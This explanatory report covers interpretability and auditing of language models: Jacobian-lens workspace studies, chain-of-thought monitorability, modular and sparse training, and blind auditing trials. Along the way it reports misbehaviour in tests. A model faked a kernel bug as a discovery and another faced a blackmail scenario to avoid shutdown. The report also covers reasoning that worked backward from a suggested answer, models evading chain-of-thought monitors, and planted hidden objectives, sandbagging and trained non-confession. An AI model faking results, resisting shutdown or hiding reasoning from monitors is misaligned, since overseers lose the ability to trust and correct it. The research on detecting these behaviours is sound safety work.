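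The leaked passwords would be a particularly difficult case, because a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, and a coding assistant may read thousands of tokens before it issues a command. The auditor would probably do better to start with a narrower question, such as whether the assistant detected that the file held passwords. She could look for a direction in its activations that represents this, then weaken or strengthen it and see whether the assistant still reads the whole file. This experiment would not require her to explain the rest of the network, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept it, as could Nanda and colleagues.

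## Shared workspaces and written reasoning as places to inspect

An auditor who wants to know whether the coding assistant detected the passwords still has to decide where in the network to look. If she can't separate the processes that contributed to its decision, she could look for a channel that they all use. Similarly, an accountant can learn a lot about a company with entangled departments if every purchase has to be entered in one ledger. Ymir's boards and OpenCog's Atomspace are shared channels that their designers built in. In a language model, the candidates are a set of activations that many layers use and the text that the model writes before it acts.

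### Competition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory* in 1988 to explain human consciousness. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's starting point as a brain made of specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely independently. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all the processors through a shared workspace. Some of these processors produce speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of. The workspace holds very little at a time, so possible contents compete to enter it.

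LIDA, a cognitive architecture developed by Stan Franklin and his colleagues, turns the theory into a cycle that repeats several times a second:

1. The agent interprets its input and retrieves related memories.
2. Small processes called attention codelets pick out items that matter to them and group these into *coalitions*.
3. The coalitions compete, and the most active one wins.
4. LIDA broadcasts the winner's content to its memories and to the processes that choose actions.
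5. The broadcast activates actions that suit the situation, and LIDA selects one.

Suppose a LIDA agent opens the configuration file. A coalition for "this file holds the access token" has an activation of 0.8, and one for "this file holds passwords" has 0.6. The first wins, and the agent copies the whole file.

A log of broadcasts would show what the agent was attending to when it chose that action. It would not show the losing coalition, so the auditor might conclude that the agent never noticed the passwords, when it had noticed them but given them a lower priority. Recording the whole competition would prevent this mistake. She would still need other records to learn why the activations were 0.8 and 0.6, or why the agent copied the file when extracting one line would also have suited the broadcast. LIDA can also carry out practised actions without a new broadcast for every step, so the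 log would contain little about those.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with one property of conscious information, that people can put it into words, and searched for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

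Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer. If h_{ℓ,t} is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of tokens where t′ is the same as t or later. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then score the vocabulary as the model does after its last layer. The result is a ranked list of words.

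Averaging matters because an activation can promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, the activation for "spider" raises the score of "eight". Averaging over 1,000 unrelated prompts should mostly remove that link and leave the activation's general tendency to promote "spider".

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, almost any activation could be written as a mixture of all these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of mixtures that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. At any layer, the part of the activations in the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of their variation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its contents are meaningful from about 38 per cent to about 92 per cent of the way through the model. After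 that, they mostly reflect the next token.

### Swapping a thought

The researchers then tested whether these directions also serve the other functions that the theory assigns to a workspace. In one test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

To test whether these directions affect the model's answer, the researchers swapped the amounts of two directions in an activation and left everything else unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" and the model answered "8". If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate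 step, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To check whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well, Gurnee and colleagues measured each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. In the reporting test, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it.

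| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer after an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the table. The remainder carries most of the variation, but it had almost no effect when the researchers stopped it from altering the J-space. So in these tasks, the J-space is close to being a channel the answer must pass through.

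Different computations can also use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions with various subjects, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was weak in the lens, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match. A better lens would help an auditor only in the second case.

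The weights offer further evidence of broadcasting. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads in those layers that seemed most specialised in copying J-space content between tokens. The model then reported a concept planted in its activations 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent, while its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

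### What bypasses the workspace

The model can also use information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, then swapped that language in the J-space for another. For a Spanish passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After "Spanish" became "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
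| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all four tasks, but it affected only the first two, so its presence alone doesn't show that the model used it.

The J-space can also lack relevant information. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the line length, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

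The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Gurnee and colleagues call the computations that survive "automatic", but they can't predict which ones will survive.

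This is a serious problem in the password case, because reading a whole file is among the most routine things a coding assistant does. The lens might show "password" while the assistant reads the file, and a swap might show that the word had no effect on the command. That would be useful evidence that the assistant detected the passwords and read the file out of something like habit, but the J-space would not reveal how the habit works.

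The timing of a reading also matters. About 25 J-lens directions are active at once, but many name aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained in the lens at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. A new topic quickly displaced the old one. If the file listed the passwords early, followed by several pages of display settings, a reading taken at the end could miss the passwords.

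### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic invited and published several commentaries on the work. In one, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, called the finding a landmark but pointed to differences from the brain. Brain activity can sustain itself in loops, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. They also wanted evidence of *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing change when information enters the human workspace.

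Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors for two countries. In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other.

In Baars's theory, a broadcast reaches every module. A language model may have no clear modules, and Patrick Butlin and his co-authors point out that many of its circuits could lie outside the workspace's direct influence without belonging to any module that receives the broadcast. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the J-space's wide influence on later computation that every decision passes through it.

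Neel Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and tests with several languages worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is less capable. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. In Claude, swapping the step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that Claude used the step to find the answer. Nanda suspects the questions for Qwen were too easy to show this.

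Others can check the method because it needs few prompts and little time. Nanda's group used 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and applied a version based on four prompts to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour.

### Reading the workspace during an audit

Anthropic has applied the lens to misbehaviour in its own tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system kernel. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

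Another test is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model called the situation a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They concluded that recognising the test had helped keep the model from attempting blackmail.

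Nanda noted that there may be a simpler explanation, since removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment changed the silent workspace and the written reasoning together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

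### When a task needs written steps

A model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, is a shared channel. The model can draw on it through attention when producing each later token, and a person can read it without special tools. It may leave out steps that mattered, depending partly on how many steps the task needs.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it must produce a token. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The lens showed 21 about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A much longer calculation probably wouldn't fit in one pass, so the model would have to write down an intermediate result and read it back, which gives it another pass through all the layers.

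The ablation experiment supports this account. With its strongest J-space contents removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps evidently served some of the functions of the internal workspace.

But a chain of thought may contain text that the answer didn't depend on, or omit something it did depend on. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the attribution graphs described earlier. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, and told it that a person had got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose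 a value for the cosine.

A safety monitor can work with reasoning that isn't fully faithful, because it only has to detect misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is the extent to which the reasoning makes this possible. An OpenAI paper, summarised by the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only a model's actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. A decision to read a file requires little reasoning, so it may leave few clues in the text even without any concealment.

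### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It inferred that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect if hard tasks force a model to write down its steps. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so long answers have not been enough to preserve it.

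Forkast, a trade publication, gives Astra a score of 60.9 per cent for controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, and describes this as an improvement. A model that can follow instructions about its reasoning is more useful to a developer who wants that reasoning in a certain format, but the same ability could let the model leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

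OpenAI answered that it relies mainly on alignment, meaning that the model should have no tendency to misbehave, and that monitoring is an additional layer of protection. It said that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors. It reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

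That is encouraging, but it can't fully replace the monitorability the company lost. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning would also have reduced the number of flags. A second layer of protection is most valuable when the first has failed without anyone noticing. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

New architectures may also make written steps less necessary. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes a vector through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. This lets the model perform more operations in sequence without writing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that the technique hadn't necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared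 that other companies would adopt it and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

### What would make such a channel reliable

An auditor can rely on a shared channel only if decisions pass through it. The best available test is to change the channel's content and check whether the action changes, then hold that content fixed and change the same information everywhere else. If the action changes only in the first step, the decision passed through the channel on that occasion. The J-space came close to this standard for questions with an intermediate step but failed it for line breaks, so a successful test for one kind of decision doesn't cover other kinds. With a chain of thought, the auditor can do the first step by editing the text and letting the model continue, but she needs access to the activations to do the second.

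*An inspector also has to be able to read the content.* The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. A list containing "password", "send" and "refuse" could mean that the assistant intends to send the password after a refusal, or to refuse to send it. A chain of thought can state such relations in a sentence, which is a large advantage if the sentence is true.

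Written reasoning is useful for inspection only if training doesn't remove the relevant content from it. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may cheat less, or it may just mention cheating less. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that a 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

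The J-space seems harder for a model to control. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept still appeared near the top of the lens in nearly every trial. But the model had not been trained to keep the concept out, and training can change what the J-space contains. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Words such as "honestly" then appeared in the J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the new directions raised the score to 0.22.

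This shows that developers can improve behaviour by putting content into the J-space. It doesn't show whether they could also remove a dangerous intention from the J-space while leaving it active elsewhere. One model in the study, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, gives some reason for concern. After safety training, words such as "fraud" became less prominent in its J-space, but the model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks. The training had also reduced the misbehaviour, so the weaker signal may have been accurate. An auditor would have to check whether the signal and the misbehaviour had fallen by similar amounts, using tasks that the developers had not used in training.

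## Networks trained so that their parts separate

Ordinary training rewards a network for good predictions, whether or not anyone can interpret the network. Developers can change the training so that it also favours separable parts. Researchers can then run a fairly controlled experiment by training similar networks with and without the change and comparing how interpretable and how capable they are.

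### Rewarding clustered connections

Ordinary training does nothing to keep related units together, because rearranging the units within a layer changes neither the network's errors nor the usual penalties on large weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave units positions, as in a brain, and penalized long connections. They found visible modules in networks trained this way on simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this kind of penalty to agents that learn from rewards. Filan and colleagues had also trained small, fully connected networks to be more clustered, with little loss of accuracy.

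Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide a layer's inputs and outputs into groups and define *clusterability* as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the prediction error minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward. The groups can be arbitrary blocks of units, since no unit has a learned function before training.

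The two-unit layer that stores functions A and B along diagonals has four input weights, all of size 0.71. If A's input and the first unit form one group, and B's input and the second unit form the other, half of the squared weight runs between groups and C is 0.5. Giving each function its own unit produces the same outputs but raises C to 1. Ordinary training is no more likely to produce one arrangement than the other, but the reward makes the second more likely.

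Golechha and colleagues first used a clustering method to divide an image network trained without the reward into two groups. The division had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They then trained networks with the reward and removed unnecessary connections to find the circuit for each class of image. On average, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters than those in the networks trained with the reward.

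The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, and rewarded clustering in its feed-forward networks. They tested the four groups by switching on one at a time. In the ordinary model, about 30 per cent of predictions failed whichever group was on, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model.

Golechha and colleagues take this as a sign of specialisation, but the results in their appendix look more like the duplication that Csordás and colleagues found. For most predictions in the modular model, only one or two groups failed when working alone, so the other two or three must each have succeeded.

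### Choosing where a network learns something

A reward for clustering leaves open what each group will learn. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way for developers to decide this themselves. In ordinary training, each example produces a *gradient*, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the change to a weight w is

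Δw = −η × m(x) × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, η is the learning rate and m(x) is usually 1 in the region that should learn from example x and 0 elsewhere. The network still uses all its units to compute its output, so the mask affects only the learning.

A developer could label every training text that contains passwords and route those texts to 100 chosen units. If this works, an auditor would know where to look for what the model learned about passwords. The developer could also delete the units to remove that knowledge, which Golechha and colleagues list among the method's benefits.

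If the developer fails to label some texts that contain passwords, units outside the chosen region can learn about passwords from them. The 100 units inside the region may also learn unrelated things unless the developer keeps ordinary texts from training them. The auditor would therefore have to test whether knowledge of passwords exists elsewhere in the network and whether the 100 units do anything else.

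### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

Each unit can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many units uses up the few connections available. Storing A and B along the diagonals of the two-unit layer takes eight connections between inputs, units and outputs, whereas giving each function its own unit takes four.

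The researchers trained these models on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of *nodes*, or circuit, that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its average activation. A node is a unit or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. A circuit passed if its average loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

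At any given task accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Gao and colleagues traced, from input to output, how a sparse model predicts the closing mark.

Suppose the model has read 20 tokens, one of which is an opening bracket followed by a double quotation mark. The first feed-forward network converts this token into two signals. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other indicates the type, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

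A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and the type to decide what to copy. The final token supplies a constant positive number, the *query*. The head multiplies the query by each token's detector signal to get a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention. With a query of 2 and made-up values for the signals, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Score | Share of attention |
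|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket and double mark | 4 | +1 | 8 | 99.4% |
| Each of the 19 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

The head outputs the attention-weighted average of the quote types, which is about +0.99. A positive output raises the score for closing with a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the output would be −0.99 and the model would close it with a single mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The model could still do the task with all nodes outside the circuit frozen, and deleting the circuit from the intact model severely damaged its performance.

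Another circuit provided an even better test, because its explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had looked for. A sparse model chooses whether to close a list with one square bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. It treats a high average as deep nesting. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation seems to apply beyond the model it came from.

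The researchers interpreted three circuits in this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

### Experts with assigned jobs

Developers can also separate a model into larger parts. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, training determines what each expert specialises in. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the specialisations. It divides each layer of an existing language model into four experts, called Language, Logic, Social and World, which correspond to networks in the human brain. The World expert, for example, corresponds to a network that is active when people remember the past or imagine the future.

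Training has three stages. The researchers first train only the experts, on a small set of examples chosen to start each one specializing in its own field. They then freeze the experts and train the router to choose among them. Finally, they train the whole model on a large collection of instructions. As described, this last stage includes nothing that keeps the experts specialized, so the researchers had to test whether they stayed that way.

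*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* tested versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. According to its project page, removing the Logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the Social expert slightly improved the scores. The Logic expert evidently contributes something to mathematical performance that the Social expert does not. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of questions depended on distinct experts, while others depended on several.

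In the case of the leaked passwords, the router's record might show that the Logic expert processed most of the command to read the file. The auditor would learn little from that about why the assistant read the whole file, since "logic" could cover almost any decision about software.

### What separation costs

These three training methods differ greatly in their reported costs:

| Training change | Model | Reported cost |
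|---|---|---|
| Reward for clustered connections | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | No loss on the tasks tested |
| Most weights forced to zero | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model |
| Experts with assigned jobs | Llama, 3 billion parameters | None; scores match or exceed comparable models |

The first row shows no loss of performance partly because Golechha and colleagues stopped raising the clusterability of individual layers of GPT-2 small when performance began to fall. They left the full trade-off for later research. A one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, a kind of clock arithmetic, became completely clustered and still solved its task, but that task is very simple.

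Some of the results for assigned experts also look better than they should. For the two broader benchmarks, the project page includes a set of scores that are the best results after removing at most one expert. Choosing the best of five versions for each group of questions would tend to raise a score even if the experts had no special jobs. The main comparison keeps all the experts in place, so it doesn't have this problem.

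There is a theoretical reason to expect separation to reduce performance somewhat. A layer can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has units, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Suppose the number doubles with every 10 units. A layer of 400 units could then hold about a trillion directions, while four separate groups of 100 could hold about 1,000 each, or 4,000 in total. Golechha and colleagues present this reduction as a benefit, since an investigator has fewer possible features to search. But it also leaves the network less room for superposition. A network with a simple task may never need that room, which could explain why separation reduces performance so little in small experiments.

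Weight-sparse models also use hardware inefficiently. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent efficient use of these circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so leading models probably won't be trained this way.

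When Gao and colleagues made the model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. However, they still found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and check whether larger models contain the patterns they find.

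A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The models were still small, and the dense model used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million parameters.

### Separating a network after training

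Researchers could avoid these drawbacks if they could separate the parts of existing models after training. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with *bridges*, which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. The two models' representations therefore correspond to some extent, but the dense model may still use its own differently.

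*Parameter decomposition* works directly on the weights of a finished network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. In the two-unit layer, one piece reads A's input and writes (0.71, 0.71), and the other reads B's input and writes (0.71, −0.71). If B's input is zero, removing the second piece changes nothing, but removing either unit would disturb A. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

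Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the method estimates how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for pieces that meet three conditions:

1. Together, they add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are important for any one input.
3. The output stays the same if the unimportant ones are partly or completely removed, in any combination.

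The last condition is hard to check because the pieces can be removed in so many combinations. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces add +5 and −5 to a token's score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing just one shifts the score by 5. If a researcher removes a random fraction of each, the average shift is only about 1.7. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the removals that do the most damage and train the pieces to withstand them.

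The method has developed quickly. Its first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), decomposed only three toy models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), that version selected a fixed number of components, choosing those that seemed to contribute most. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the search less sensitive to its settings, reduced the computation it needed, and decomposed slightly larger models. The 2026 version decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas Neel Nanda's group applied the J-lens to a model about 6,000 times that size.

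Bushnaq and colleagues, who work mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report that their pieces are about as interpretable as the features of transcoders and give a better trade-off between using few parts and reproducing the network's output. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, but the researchers could still identify specific jobs for them. An auditor who treated each head as a module would have divided these layers in the wrong places. In a small demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

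The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If that were false, the search should fail visibly, because nearly every piece would be important for every input. The results are therefore some evidence that this small model has separable computations, though they don't establish that a larger one does.

### Whether a labelled part does only that job

To justify a part's label, researchers have to check what else depends on that part.

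Golechha and colleagues switched off each of the four groups in their image network and measured accuracy on all ten classes. One group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, but with ten classes and four groups, some groups must serve several classes. The group that mainly recognised ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the researchers suggested that it might respond to pointed fronts. It might equally respond to blue backgrounds, which Csordás and colleagues had noticed in pictures of the same three classes. Switching off the group can't show which of these features it responds to, so showing the network ships on a green background would be a better test.

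In the sparse model, the parts that close a string have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine. Gao and colleagues checked when each node was active across their whole collection of code, and found that some nodes had a single meaning but others did not. For harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over nodes that also did other things. The sufficiency tests freeze nodes at their average, which is less demanding than replacing them with values from other inputs. The researchers say that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test.

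The evidence for assigned experts was also uneven. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to find specialised areas of the brain. In an early version of the results, they found units in the Language expert with the language test, and mainly in the Logic expert with the test for demanding reasoning. They found none in the Social expert with the test for understanding other minds, and attributed this to a small test set.

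Parameter decomposition comes closest to building the check into its training. If a piece is supposed to matter only for closing brackets, the network must still work without it on all other text, even when a search chooses other unimportant pieces to remove with it to cause as much damage as possible. This tests when the piece matters, but a person or another language model still has to describe what those cases have in common.

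### Writing the system as plain code

A more radical proposal, from 2024, is to replace trained networks with ordinary programs wherever possible. Language models would write the programs, and people and automated tests would check each change before it is accepted. Small neural networks would remain for jobs such as recognising shapes. Like AERA, the system would consist of pieces that a person can read, but its pieces would also have descriptive names and a record of why each one was added.

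Supporters point to Stockfish, a chess program that already played far better than any human before it used a neural network. Over several years, it gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. That gain is enough for the later version to score about 98 per cent against the earlier one.

People can write down exact rules for chess, but not for recognising a flower. In an early prototype, small networks detected petals and the discs at the centre of flowers, and further steps combined the results. The prototype told flowers from other images with just under 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent for an ordinary small network and 50 per cent for guessing.

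The main objection is that a capable program could become as hard to survey as a network. In their own rough estimate, supporters allow for 10 million concepts at 10 lines each, or 100 million lines of code. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines every working day would need more than 400 years. Automated tests can check much more than a person can read, but they cover only the situations that a person or language model included in them. The code might also be deceptive. Programmers have held contests to write harmful code that looks innocent, and a capable language model might write such code too.

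A program would still make parts of an audit easier. To investigate leaked passwords, the auditor could search the code for every command that sends data outside the company, then work backwards through the conditions for each one. She can't search a network's weights that way. But if the conditions in the program depended on thousands of rules spread through the code, she might find the line that sent the passwords without being able to explain why it ran.

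## Audits of general-purpose AI systems

Researchers who audit a deployed model usually don't know what there is to find, so they can't tell how much they have missed. Blind trials avoid this problem. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another group tries to find the misbehaviour without being told what it is.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In a 2025 trial, Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a model trained to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring of its work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Black-box* access, which lets auditors send a model text and read its replies, was not enough to identify these models in that trial.

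Human teams are hard to assemble, and they can't repeat a trial once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for the agent to investigate. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

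The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. The resulting models often confessed when asked, which a model hiding something serious might not do, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The milder form of this training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter form also penalised confessions.

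The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times in each condition, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Three of the tools change the kind of text the model continues. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. With *text completion*, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool came in a basic version, where the investigator wrote its own prompts, and an expanded version, where a second language model generated many varied prompts.

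| Extra tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Expanded text completion | 58.0% |
| Expanded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Expanded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The basic tools made so little difference partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Petri's transcripts helped the investigator find some behaviours but distracted it from others. With them, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

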